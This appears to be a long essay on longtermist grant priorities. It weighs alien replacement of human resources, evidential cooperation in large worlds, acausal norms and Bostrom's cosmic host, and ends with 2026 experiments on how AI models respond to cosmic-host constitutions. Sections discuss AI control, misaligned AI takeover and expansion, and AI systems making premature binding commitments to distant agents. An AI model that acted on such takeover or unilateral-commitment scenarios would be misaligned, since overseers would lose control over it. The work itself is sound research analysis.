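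If we ignore copies, the recovered share is at most 50% on Cook's estimates and at most 1% on Finnveden's, and Riché accepts that his first hypothesis is then mostly wrong. So the 84% figure depends on the same disputed step as Tomasik's argument about simulations, although SIA would produce the same weights even for someone who considers only the effects of her own actions. A director who rejects both SIA and the idea of choosing for her copies has little reason to accept that figure.

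If she is unsure which way to count, Riché suggests that she should still use roughly the higher figure, because a choice made for an enormous number of copies has much more at stake than a choice made for one. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. It is the same appeal to large stakes that Carlsmith described for acausal reasoning, and she may not want to decide that way. If she instead split her confidence evenly between the two ways of counting, the recovered share would be at most 67% on Cook's estimates and about a third on Finnveden's.

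Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here after us and settle the same galaxies. That would raise the recovered share, even for someone who ignores copies. But stars would keep burning out until another civilization arrived, which could take tens of billions of years. Riché's rough guess is that this delay would waste about 6% of the resources, lowering the recovered share from 84% to 79%.

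### Would aliens do as much good?

For the second hypothesis, Riché starts from a principle of mediocrity: without information that sets humanity apart, we should expect our civilization to do about as much good as others. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, the part of the series on this question, he argues that the civilizations that matter have won a long sequence of competitions. Their chemistry had to produce life quickly, and their planet had to stay habitable for billions of years. Their species had to become dominant, probably as a social land animal that learned well from others. Then the most productive regions, countries and companies pulled ahead of their rivals. The few individuals who end up shaping a space-faring civilization may therefore differ much less from one civilization to another than we imagine.

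This argument is more persuasive about abilities than about values. A species that can't cooperate will never build a starship, but members of a group can cooperate with each other and still be cruel to outsiders, as they have in many human societies. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* also says that it doesn't review the arguments on the other side. One of these, from *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, is that settlement by aliens, by another species from Earth or by uncontrolled AI could be worse in expectation than settlement by our descendants.

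Riché's speculative guess is that other civilizations would produce 95–99% as much value as ours from the same resources, but he uses 90% in his calculations to be cautious. Multiplying by the 84% gives 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756, so about three quarters of the value would survive our extinction. This is the lower end of the 75–90% cut he proposes in the value of reducing extinction risk. The upper end requires others to replace 90% of what we would have achieved, which could happen if they used resources as well as we would and recovered 90% of them. Riché reads that 90% recovery figure from Cook's results by counting copies without weighting them by how many resources each would control.

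The general calculation is short. Call the value of our own long-term future 1. If others recover a share r of the resources and use them u times as well as we would, they produce ru without us. Extinction therefore costs

1 − ru

of the value that longtermists originally assigned to it.

| Value of u | Cost of extinction if r = 0.84 | Cost of extinction if r = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 36% |
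| 0.9 | 24% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 68% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 142% | 132% |

The last row describes aliens who would fill our galaxies with suffering. Extinction is then worse than the original estimate, because we would lose our own future and leave its resources to aliens who would do harm with them. A u of zero might describe machines that spread efficiently and feel nothing. If aliens would do much better than us, extinction becomes a net gain, though only in the long-term part of the calculation. The deaths of eight billion people are bad whatever happens to distant galaxies, and Riché agrees that the ordinary reasons to prevent nuclear war and pandemics remain.

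The right value of u depends partly on ethics. Someone who thinks that intelligent beings tend to discover the same moral truths can put it close to one. Someone who cares about particular human things, such as our kinds of love and humour, should put it much lower, because even kind and happy aliens might not value them.

### Silent and expanding catastrophes

If aliens would use the resources humanity leaves behind, existential catastrophes are not all about equally bad. Longtermists often treat them as if they were, because in each one humanity loses nearly everything it could have had. But after a pandemic that kills everyone, aliens would get humanity's share of the cosmos, whereas an AI that kills everyone and then expands would take that share itself and might keep aliens out permanently.

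Riché argues that an AI that has killed its makers should not get the same u as an alien civilization, because aliens at our stage might still give their own AI good goals, while we already know that this AI's makers failed to do so. This seems right, at least for an AI whose goals have nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing.

He models the difference by giving a value of 100, say, to a future in which an aligned civilization expands from Earth, meaning one that pursues good values effectively. A misaligned AI that expands gets zero. In his optimistic scenario, we have an even chance of alignment, an aligned civilization always expands, and a misaligned AI expands half the time. Two thirds of the futures in which something expands from Earth are then good, so their average value is 67. If others would replace three quarters of that, a silent Earth is worth 50. His formulas then give these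 gains from three kinds of success:

| What the work changes | Gain if space stays empty | Gain if others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A silent Earth becomes an average expanding civilization | 67 | 17 |
| An expanding misaligned AI becomes an aligned one | 100 | 100 |
| An expanding misaligned AI becomes a silent Earth | 0 | 50 |

Accounting for alien civilizations cuts the value of preventing a silent Earth by three quarters but doesn't change the value of turning a bad expansion into a good one. Improving the expansion therefore goes from one and a half times as valuable as preventing a silent Earth to six times as valuable. This favours technical work on giving AI good goals, and governance that makes developers more likely to use that work, over work that mainly keeps humanity alive.

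The last row is a reason to do work that would otherwise achieve nothing in this model. Riché calls this work "Plan B" and suggests, for example, training early AI systems to want not to colonize space. If alignment succeeded, developers could remove the preference later, and if it failed, the AI might at least leave the galaxies to other civilizations. The gain is large only if those civilizations would use them well. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, we have a 1% chance of alignment and he assumes that aliens do about as badly, so a silent Earth is worth only about 1.5. Plan B makes most sense to someone who thinks humanity is much worse at alignment than other civilizations, and it's hard to see what evidence could support that.

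Work against the misuse of AI, such as stopping someone from using it to design a pandemic, would fall in value for the same reason as biosecurity. The effect on AI control, the attempt to stop AI systems from causing harm even if their goals turn out to be bad, is harder to judge. Control applies mainly to fairly early systems, and Riché points out that an AI may be able to destroy humanity before it can survive without us. Designing a weapon takes only intellectual work, but keeping power stations and chip factories running takes physical work that machines may learn later. If control prevents a weak AI from leaving Earth without a civilization, and a stronger misaligned AI then takes over and expands into space, the long-term result could be worse than if nobody had intervened.

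Riché mentions this possibility but considers it unlikely to make control harmful overall. Controlled AI systems could help with alignment research, and catching one misbehaving might persuade governments to take the danger seriously. The director would also need to be very sure of her estimates about aliens before she counted early human extinction as the lesser evil, and the evidence is nowhere near strong enough to justify that confidence.

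How much the argument should change AI safety work therefore depends on whether an AI able to kill us would also go on to expand. If almost every such AI would, few AI catastrophes would be silent. Preventing an AI takeover would then keep its value, and the argument would mainly lower the value of work against nuclear war and pandemics. If many such AIs would destroy themselves along with us, the argument would also substantially lower the value of AI safety work.

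### Objections and replies

Some critics of the series accept much of the reasoning but point out that it reduces the value of preventing extinction by at most about a factor of ten. Riché agrees, and says the reduction would be larger only if we learned that the universe is more crowded than current estimates suggest, perhaps because intelligent life can arise around red dwarfs, or that Earth would soon produce another intelligent species. A factor of ten is small next to the numbers in Bostrom's argument, since a tenth of 10^38 lives is still 10^37, so it doesn't give the director a reason to reject longtermism. But it could easily change how she divides money between biosecurity and alignment, because her estimates of what each grant achieves may differ by less than that.

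Others object that alien values are guesswork, even when expressed as numbers. Riché replies that ignorance supports his hypothesis: the less we know about how human ancestry affects the far future, the less reason we have to expect our civilization to do better or worse than others. This is a fair answer to anyone who would set the value of alien civilizations at zero, since that is also a guess, but it doesn't make his own guess reliable. He gives an 80% chance that u is between 0.25 and 2. With r at 0.84, extinction would destroy 79% of the original value if u is 0.25, and add 68% if u is 2. Only the average of u matters in an expected-value calculation, and Riché sets that average close to one almost entirely because of the principle of mediocrity.

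A related objection is that we can steer our own future but not anyone else's. Riché answers that his second hypothesis compares how much value civilizations produce in total, not how much of it we control. That is correct, but the objection leads to a harder problem. Suppose our future is worth V as things stand, and we could make it much better or let it become much worse. We then have to decide which of these human futures we should expect the average alien civilization to match, and choosing V looks arbitrary.

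Riché replies that the choice hardly matters if the possible values differ by less than about 1%, and that they would differ by more only if we could predict the effects of our actions much better, for instance if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. This conflicts with his view that longtermists should prioritize alignment. If nothing we do can change the value of our future by more than 1%, alignment work can't be very valuable either.

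It is better to compare our prospects with those of a typical civilization at our stage, and to update the comparison as ours improve. Suppose that if we went extinct, aliens would recover 84% of the resources we would have used and have a 50% chance of a good future. On a scale where a good future with all those resources is worth 100, our extinction would leave an expected value of 42. If our own chance of a good future is also 50%, our survival adds only 8. If alignment work raises our chance to 80%, our survival adds 38, nearly five times as much. Success at alignment would therefore restore much of the value that preventing extinction loses under Riché's argument.

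## Acausal arguments: should distant agents' values change our plans?

Tomasik's argument about simulations and Riché's 84% both depend on the director choosing for all her copies at once. Whether she should think that way is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose given what you believe and want. A large enough universe also contains agents who aren't her copies but reason much as she does, and who have different goals. If her choices are evidence about theirs, she may have a reason to spend some of her ten million dollars on what they want.

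### Playing against a copy

Carlsmith imagines a computer program that only wants money for itself. Someone copies it exactly, puts the copy in a distant room and gives both programs the same choice: send the other a million dollars, or take a thousand. If you are the original, your payoffs are:

| | The copy sends | The copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

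This is a prisoner's dilemma. You get $1,000 more by taking, whatever the copy does, but if you both take, you each get far less than if you had both sent.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, show that evidential and causal decision theory both maximize expected value, but use different probabilities for each outcome O, whose value is V(O):

Evidential value of act A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

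Causal value of act A = Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given that you do A. P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if you were to do A, so it leaves out anything that A is evidence for but doesn't cause.

On causal decision theory you should take the thousand. Your act can't change the probability p that the copy sends, so sending is worth 1,000,000p and taking is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. On evidential decision theory the probability depends on what you do. Let a be the chance that the copy sends if you send, and b the chance that it sends if you take. Sending is better when

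(a − b) × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

which means a − b must be more than 0.1%. For a perfect copy it is 100%. A near-copy with a different history would also do, provided your sending makes it at least slightly more likely that the near-copy sends.

Carlsmith thinks that taking the thousand when you face a perfect copy of yourself is crazy, because the only possible outcomes are the two in which you both do the same thing. He finds the argument less compelling when the match is imperfect. Most decision theorists who take a side favour causal decision theory, partly because of cases where an act is evidence of an outcome but doesn't influence it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion both kills people and makes them smoke. Smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure, even though doing so wouldn't affect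 whether you have the lesion.

Its defenders reply that you can already feel the urge to smoke, and that this urge is the bad news, so acting on it tells you nothing more. The reply works in many versions of the case, though perhaps not when people can't observe what drives their choices. It also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to cooperate with distant agents. If the director already knows all the reasons that incline her to cooperate, her final decision may tell her little about everyone else that she couldn't have predicted.

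### From twenty letters to a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a twenty-player game adapted from one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone keeps. The players can't communicate, but they know that they think alike about strange problems like this one.

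Suppose your giving raises by d the probability that each of the 19 other players gives. You gain 19 × $2 × d in expectation and lose $5, so giving is better if d is above about 13%. With a million other players, d would only have to be above 0.00025%, so weak correlations can matter a great deal when there are enough players.

On Earth this rarely changes what anyone should do. We usually have much better evidence about how other people will behave than our own choices, and we can make agreements with them. Oesterheld's idea was to apply the reasoning to agents we can never observe or affect, which people now call evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. The argument has four premises:

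1. The universe is very large, and contains vast numbers of agents beyond our reach.
2. Some of them think about decisions like this one much as we do, so our choice is evidence about theirs.
3. Some of those agents have different values from ours, and they and we both care about what happens in places we will never see.
4. Agents can sometimes do a lot for each other's values at little cost to their own.

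If all four premises are true, we should give some weight to the values of these distant agents, because doing so is evidence that they give some weight to ours. If the third premise is false, there is nothing to trade. Someone who cares only about her own family gets no benefit from kindness in another galaxy, and we can't help an agent who doesn't care what happens on Earth.

In Oesterheld's main example, you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has very little of it left. You can reduce suffering a bit more, which is worth 1 by your values, or help build a flourishing society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents who care about such things. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a fascinating world full of misery. She can make it slightly more interesting, or relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what she cares about.

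Suppose the universe contains equal numbers of suffering reducers and art lovers who face these choices. Your decision to help the art lovers raises the probability that another suffering reducer does the same by s, and the probability that an art lover helps your side by d. Each suffering reducer who switches costs your values 1, and each art lover who switches gives them 100. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

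100d > s.

Once there are enough agents for your own act to be negligible, a bigger universe with more agents makes the total gain or loss bigger but doesn't change which one you should expect. If s is 50% and d is 5%, you gain 5 and lose 0.5 for each pair of agents. If d is only 0.1%, you gain 0.1 and still lose 0.5.

### The wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that even a director who thinks causal decision theory is probably right should usually follow evidential decision theory, because much more is at stake if the evidential theory is true.

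The argument uses a version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about prediction. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. You can take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in box B only if she predicted you would take it alone.

Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the extra dose in box A saves one more life. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only box B, which saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives. Taking both saves an expected 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives, which is 8.8 fewer.

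Now suppose you give evidential decision theory a probability of only 1% and causal decision theory 99%. Weighting each theory's difference by your confidence in it gives 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for taking one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for taking both, so taking both wins by a factor of 11.25. But if N other people face similar boxes, and your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, the evidential stakes grow by a factor of 1 + 0.01N. The causal stakes stay the same because you don't cause anyone else's choice. The two options tie when N is 1,025. By one of Bostrom's estimates, Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives, so there could easily be that many people who think somewhat as you do.

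By the same formula, someone with one-in-a-million confidence in evidential decision theory would need about 11 million weakly correlated people, still a tiny fraction of 10^16. At that point the argument has much the same form as fanaticism, with a huge prize making up for a very low probability.

#### Putting two theories on one scale

The calculation assumes that a life saved counts equally under both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a decision theory is a method for pursuing your values, so changing the method shouldn't change how much you value a life. Critics might reply that this assumption unfairly favours evidential decision theory, since only its stakes grow with the number of correlated agents.

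"The Evidentialist's Wager" gives a case in which the evidential stakes shrink. You can take or leave a box containing $10,000 for charity. The charity gets the contents of a second box either way, and a 99% reliable predictor has put $20,000 in it if it predicted you would leave the first. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to an organization that undoes the charity's work. The causal stakes are $10,000, while the twin reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800. Comparing the two theories on a common scale therefore doesn't guarantee that evidential decision theory has more at stake. It usually will in a large universe, though, which is enough for the wager to work.

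The director could also reject the whole method. She might follow the theory she thinks most likely, or divide her budget among the theories in proportion to her confidence in each. On the second plan, if she had 1% confidence in evidential decision theory, she would spend $100,000 of her $10 million as it recommends, however many agents there are.

Letting the stakes matter has some intuitive support. If box A held only a stick of gum and box B might hold a million doses of the cure, taking the gum would seem reckless. In an experiment that MacAskill, Vallinder and others ran, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to evidential decision theory. But a rule for choosing between decision theories is itself a sort of decision theory, so we can be uncertain about it too, and then about the rule for resolving that uncertainty. The paper leaves this regress unsolved,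 and treats it as an open question whether people ought to hedge in this way.

An infinite universe also poses a problem, because infinitely many people are cured whether the director's counterparts take one box or two, so the totals are the same. She could compare the results inside larger and larger regions around her, which again favors taking one box. But this method can rank one world above another just because the people who do well are closer to her, even if the same people exist in both and are equally well off. Other methods have other problems, and some leave most infinite worlds impossible to compare.

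Even if the wager succeeds, it doesn't tell the director which research grant to fund. Everyone in the box problem wants to save lives and knows which act does that, but she doesn't know which grant distant agents would want her to choose. Having a vast number of agents involved would magnify a mistake as much as a success. Carlsmith takes the wager seriously as a reason to pay attention to acausal influence, but he strongly suspects that attempts to use it across the universe with our present understanding will look misguided later, even if the decision theory is right.

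### Choosing a compromise

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among agents who can't talk to each other. In his simplest example, Alice and Bob are in different places, and each cares about what happens in both places. Alice has 10 units of money and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units spent on them in one place are worth √(2x) to him.

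If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4 and Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11. Both do better because the first units spent on Bob's goals where Alice lives achieve much more than the last units Bob was spending on them at home.

Treutlein proves that a compromise wastes possible gains unless everyone maximizes the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Here, that means Alice and Bob must spend equal amounts on Bob's goals. They still have to decide how much:

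| Spending on Bob's goals | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (Alice 0, Bob 5) | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1.25 each | 12.50 | 3.16 |
| 1.85 each | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| 2.50 each | 10 | 4.47 |

Alice would prefer 1.25 and Bob 2.50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, is 1.85. Treutlein thinks that similar agents might independently settle on this solution because it follows from a few simple and plausible principles. Oesterheld had suggested putting everyone's values on a common scale and maximizing a weighted sum, but some ways of setting the scale would leave certain agents worse off than if they had not cooperated.

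In this example, failing to coordinate does little harm. If Alice spends 1.25 on Bob's goals while Bob spends 2.50 on them, she gets 11.25 and he gets 3.82, almost as much as under the Nash solution. They do much worse if they are wrong about what the other wants or whether the other exists.

A second example shows how much depends on that. Suppose there are two types of agent with one unit of money each, and that money spent on either type's goals has square-root returns. Each agent thinks a fraction q of the others belong to the other type. If everyone gives a share x to the other type's goals, the average value each agent expects from another is

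(1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x.

Choosing the best x gives a gain over selfishness of √(1 + (q/(1 − q))²) − 1:

| Fraction of others thought to have different values (q) | Share of money given to the other type | Gain over selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When q is small, making it ten times smaller makes the gain about a hundred times smaller, because there are fewer partners and each gives less. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic, since money then loses its usefulness faster and each side has more to gain from the other's first few units.

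When there are more than two agents, they must also decide who is in the agreement. A subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among its own members, and cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Since the agents never actually negotiate, the director would have to guess which group distant agents like her have in mind.

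The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL) recommends using rules of thumb, because consulting a detailed model of the compromise for every decision would be far too noisy and laborious. One natural rule, which Oesterheld proposes, is to help other value systems when they would gain much more than your own would lose.

### What ECL would change about AI work

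The most useful list of practical consequences comes from Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, though it gives only his own views. He limits himself to values for which effects on distant parts of the universe matter most. Several of his suggestions would change how the director ranks projects:

| Change in priorities | Finnveden's estimate of its importance |
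|---|---|
| Do more to make future AI systems treat alien civilizations well | Could make this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable |
| Shape AI so that, if it ends up misaligned, it still has traits that distant misaligned AIs would favour | Possibly valuable, but very hard to tell which changes help |
| Do less to prevent extinction from causes other than AI | Minor: unlikely to halve the value of this work |
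| Do less to prevent AI takeover | Minor: unlikely to halve the value of this work |
| Do more to prevent suffering, if more distant agents share that aim than share our idea of a good future | Five times as valuable in one illustration |

The estimate for extinction works like Riché's. Finnveden's 2019 figures implied that aliens would recover about two thirds of the space, and he'd be surprised if ECL meant we should value their use of it more than half as much as ours. Extinction would then still destroy at least two thirds of the original value. Preventing AI takeover and preventing other causes of extinction both lose some priority, so the choice between them changes even less.

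The first row of the table is the most likely to affect funding decisions. An AI that cooperates with other civilizations could benefit agents whose decisions resemble ours, whether or not we manage to give it our values. A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might also treat us better, perhaps leaving humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone. *Implications of ECL* notes that this requires distant agents who value preserving young civilizations more than other uses an AI could make of the same resources.

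It is less clear what to do about how AI systems reason. Oesterheld thinks that making sure superintelligent AI reasons correctly about decision theory may be the most important practical implication. Finnveden worries that AI systems might think about these subjects too early. They might make rash commitments to improve their bargaining position, or lose opportunities to cooperate by learning certain facts. He suggests it might be better to keep early systems away from the topic until they and we understand it better. Treutlein adds that promoting ECL could worsen other dangers from advanced AI. So a grant to teach AI systems about ECL could easily do harm, even if ECL is correct.

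The remaining suggestions mostly support cooperation that people already have reasons for. Longtermists who mainly want to create good lives and those who mainly want to prevent suffering should look for ways to help each other with little sacrifice, and avoid projects that badly damage the other side's aims. They should also choose their work more by what they are good at and less by which values they hold. The suggestions also shift priority from fighting over whose values will control the future toward reducing risks that everyone wants to avoid. Finnveden considers this shift small in practice, since rivalry between AI companies or between the United States and China isn't mainly a dispute about what should happen across the universe.

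People who share a small field can repay favours and remember betrayals, so they would have most of these reasons even without ECL. ECL might make them a little more generous when repayment is unlikely. The director can accept that advice without settling the decision theory.

### Do agents with other values decide as we do?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should affect what humans and early AI systems do, and thinks the same is probably true for advanced superintelligences. On his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others.

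This bears on whether 100d > s. If d is far smaller than s, cooperating is mainly evidence that people with the director's own values will give up what they want and get little in return from anyone else. Finnveden had considered the same possibility. He thought the correlation across values might be strong because the argument for ECL looks almost the same whatever you care about, so people with different values should respond to it in similar ways. But a person's choice is probably the best evidence about people who are especially like her, and sharing her values may be an important part of being like her. He guessed that his decisions were at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones.

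If the ratio is 10%, an opportunity to give others 100 by giving up 1 is still excellent, because the gain is ten times the loss. If the ratio is 0.1%, even that opportunity loses. Ordinary trades gain much less. Treutlein argues that doubts about similarity can go into the same number as doubts about how common other types are. On this approach, if equal numbers of agents hold each set of values, a 10% ratio makes q about 9% in the square-root example, and the gain is about half of one percent. The conclusion therefore depends on a ratio that nobody knows how to measure, and on how often very lopsided opportunities come up.

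Some critics think the ratio is probably low. They argue that if someone makes decisions just as the director does, this is probably because the two have similar brains, educations and experiences, which would tend to give them similar values too. They draw an analogy with evolution, where two animals that look and behave almost identically usually share a recent ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but they rarely match so closely.

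The critics add that correlations between real people are fragile. The director might accept or reject ECL depending on her mood or who explains it to her. If her choice is weak evidence of what she would have done yesterday, it is surely weaker evidence of what an alien would do. This is a good reason to expect weak correlations in general, but fragility lowers s as well as d, and whether cooperation is worthwhile depends only on the ratio between them. Fragility alone therefore doesn't show that she should ignore distant values.

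The critics' strongest point is that she may not be able to work out what the relevant agents value. Theories of biological and cultural evolution might tell her something about what intelligent beings typically want. But the agents who matter for ECL are those whose decisions correlate with hers, and they might be a very odd sample. Without knowing their values, she could give up some of her own goals to help agents whose choices have nothing to do with hers. The critics therefore recommend that she keep her existing priorities until someone finds a reliable way to identify these agents and what they want.

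She can't avoid this problem by estimating the correlations first and then choosing, because, as Treutlein explains, working out how an agent like her would respond to such an argument is already part of deciding how she will respond. The other agent is in the same position. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

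These objections make it hard to identify an extremely lopsided opportunity, though they don't refute the advice to take one when it appears. The art lover and the suffering reducer each know exactly what the other wants and can provide it with little sacrifice, whereas the director is choosing between grants for interpretability research and biosecurity.

### Acausal norms and AI safety

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) reaches a similar practical conclusion without rejecting acausal reasoning. It discusses acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate work out enough about each other to reach an agreement. In the usual story, one civilization simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on. One might then make some paperclips because the other likes them, and the other might look after some animals in return.

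Critch thinks this story has the wrong focus. In his view, civilizations could reason about each other with arguments or proofs, which need far less computing power than simulations inside simulations. He also thinks they would do better to ask what a great many civilizations could agree on than to look for one trading partner. This leads him to the idea of something like a society with shared norms, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host, meaning the powerful beings or civilizations whose preferences might set norms across the cosmos.

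He expects many of those norms to be familiar ones about respecting boundaries, such as not entering someone's home without their consent or, for an alien civilization, not visiting Earth without ours. He also thinks acausal norms are unlikely to forbid a species from trying to survive, since most species want to go on existing and would not agree to such a rule. But he doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, any more than humans do. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore remains about as important as before, and people have slightly more reason to be honest, peaceful and kind.

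One reviewer of the post agreed with much of this but doubted that human moral philosophy is a good guide to what distant civilizations would agree on. Most of them might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for a reason we haven't thought of. Powerful agents might have little to fear from others and so little reason to follow the norms. They might also consider humans too primitive to count, or decide that we have forfeited any claim to protection by how we treat animals. The reviewer also found little mathematical support for giving boundaries a central place.

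These are fair objections to Critch's confidence about what the norms contain. But they don't give the director a different plan, because she can't redirect a grant towards a norm she knows nothing about. And if there are no acausal norms, she still has her ordinary reasons for AI safety work.

Finnveden expects later generations to be in a better position to act on ECL, because they should know more about what other civilizations value and will be the ones deciding how to use space. That is a reason to postpone most of the work, as long as earlier choices don't take those decisions away from them. An AI system could take them away by making binding commitments to distant agents before anyone understood the consequences, so a director who gives ECL even modest weight has some reason to fund research on preventing this.

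## Experiments on how AI models treat cosmic arguments

Finnveden feared that AI systems would bind themselves to distant agents too early. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, was more concerned about an AI that ignores such agents. He argued that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects the norms of a cosmic host. In 2026 several groups tested how existing AI models respond to instructions and choices of this kind.

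### The case for a cosmic host

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several separate ways. If we live in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some physical theories imply a vast number of other universes, and the gods of many religions would also qualify as hosts.

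The host might not control our part of the cosmos, because its members may be too far away or, if they are simulators, may have reasons not to interfere. Bostrom compares such simulators to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but refuse to inject a serum that would guarantee it. The host's members could still influence us indirectly, by predicting how we act and basing what they do in places we care about partly on those predictions. Norms might arise because civilizations come to want similar things as they mature, or because they model each other and settle on common rules.

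Our prudential reason to follow such norms is that our interests might depend on it. The moral reasons resemble familiar ones. A guest has some reason to follow the rules of the house, even odd ones. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it may still have a duty to leave it open. And if there are objective moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about those too.

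Bostrom thinks alignment should aim to give an AI good goals and also make it a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates and doesn't insist on its own values at any cost. He suspects that a host would care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its exact goals. It would help if limited resources could satisfy those goals. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, whereas an AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, and would gamble if the odds were slightly better. Building an AI with easily satisfied goals may be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes, so the director could fund research on this.

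The proposal also affects how we should think about delaying AI. A host that expects a cooperative superintelligence would dislike anything that makes us less likely ever to build one. Bostrom contrasts two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause ends when the rivals catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to halt all advanced AI, and support for the halt might grow until it became permanent. But the host might want us to spend longer on alignment, and Bostrom finds it very unclear whether the host would prefer later AI.

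One of his appendices considers the possibility that alignment failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and that such AIs make up most of the host. The host might then prefer that we fail too, though it is hard to see why we would have a moral reason to please such a host. If failures instead produce AIs with competing goals that can never be fully satisfied, the host might prefer that we succeed. So the advice to the director can reverse depending on facts about alien AI that nobody can check.

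### What the proposal assumes

Critics of the idea list five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilizations are rational in a sense we would recognize.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

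The second is doubtful because messages between distant stars can take thousands of years, which makes agreements hard to negotiate and harder to enforce. If one civilization is strong enough to impose its will on the rest, its rules are closer to commands than to norms. We might still be wise to obey, but we would no longer be like a considerate guest. Civilizations that never make contact would have to coordinate by predicting each other, which works only if they reason in similar ways.

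As for the third, advanced civilizations might not want to influence anyone. They might hide for fear of attack, or shut down for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient. If the host contains only a small share of advanced civilizations, there is less reason to treat its preferences as the norms of the cosmos.

Astronomers might one day find evidence about the first three assumptions, and the fourth is a question for moral philosophy. The fifth is about AI, but we have no superintelligence to test. Researchers can instead give present-day models written instructions to take a cosmic host seriously and see whether the models' choices change. They can also try to find out whether the models respond to the reasoning or only to the mention of aliens and simulations.

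### Writing constitutions for a superintelligence

A 2026 project called *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* had AI models amend a constitution, a document that sets out the values an AI should act on. The starting text had 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments. Five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and Kyoto School philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model then combined the amendments into one document, assuming either a 10% or a 90% credence in the host.

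The researchers then gave various models 30 short scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, the model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms, whatever those might be. The models answered first without a constitution and then with one in the prompt, usually three times each way.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time without a constitution, 35% with the 90% version and about 3% with the 10% version. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 7% without a constitution to about 10% with the 90% version. Three runs of 30 scenarios give 90 answers, so the 90% version changed about fifteen of Gemini's answers and about three of Claude's. Claude's change could easily be chance. Gemini's is more convincing because the two constitutions moved it in opposite directions, although the three answers to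 each scenario are not independent.

Even models from one company reacted differently to the 90% constitution:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 seems to have treated the document mainly as a reason to care about suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which already favoured reducing suffering, chose the cosmic answer less often than before. A developer couldn't assume that a document like this would make an AI respect the host.

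To separate the reasoning from the subject matter, the researchers wrote another constitution that left out the host, aliens and simulations. It kept only the decision-theoretic content, such as choosing as if you were setting a policy for every agent like you. With this constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 25 points towards the cosmic answer, further than it had with the cosmic language included. This suggests that the model was responding to more than the mention of aliens.

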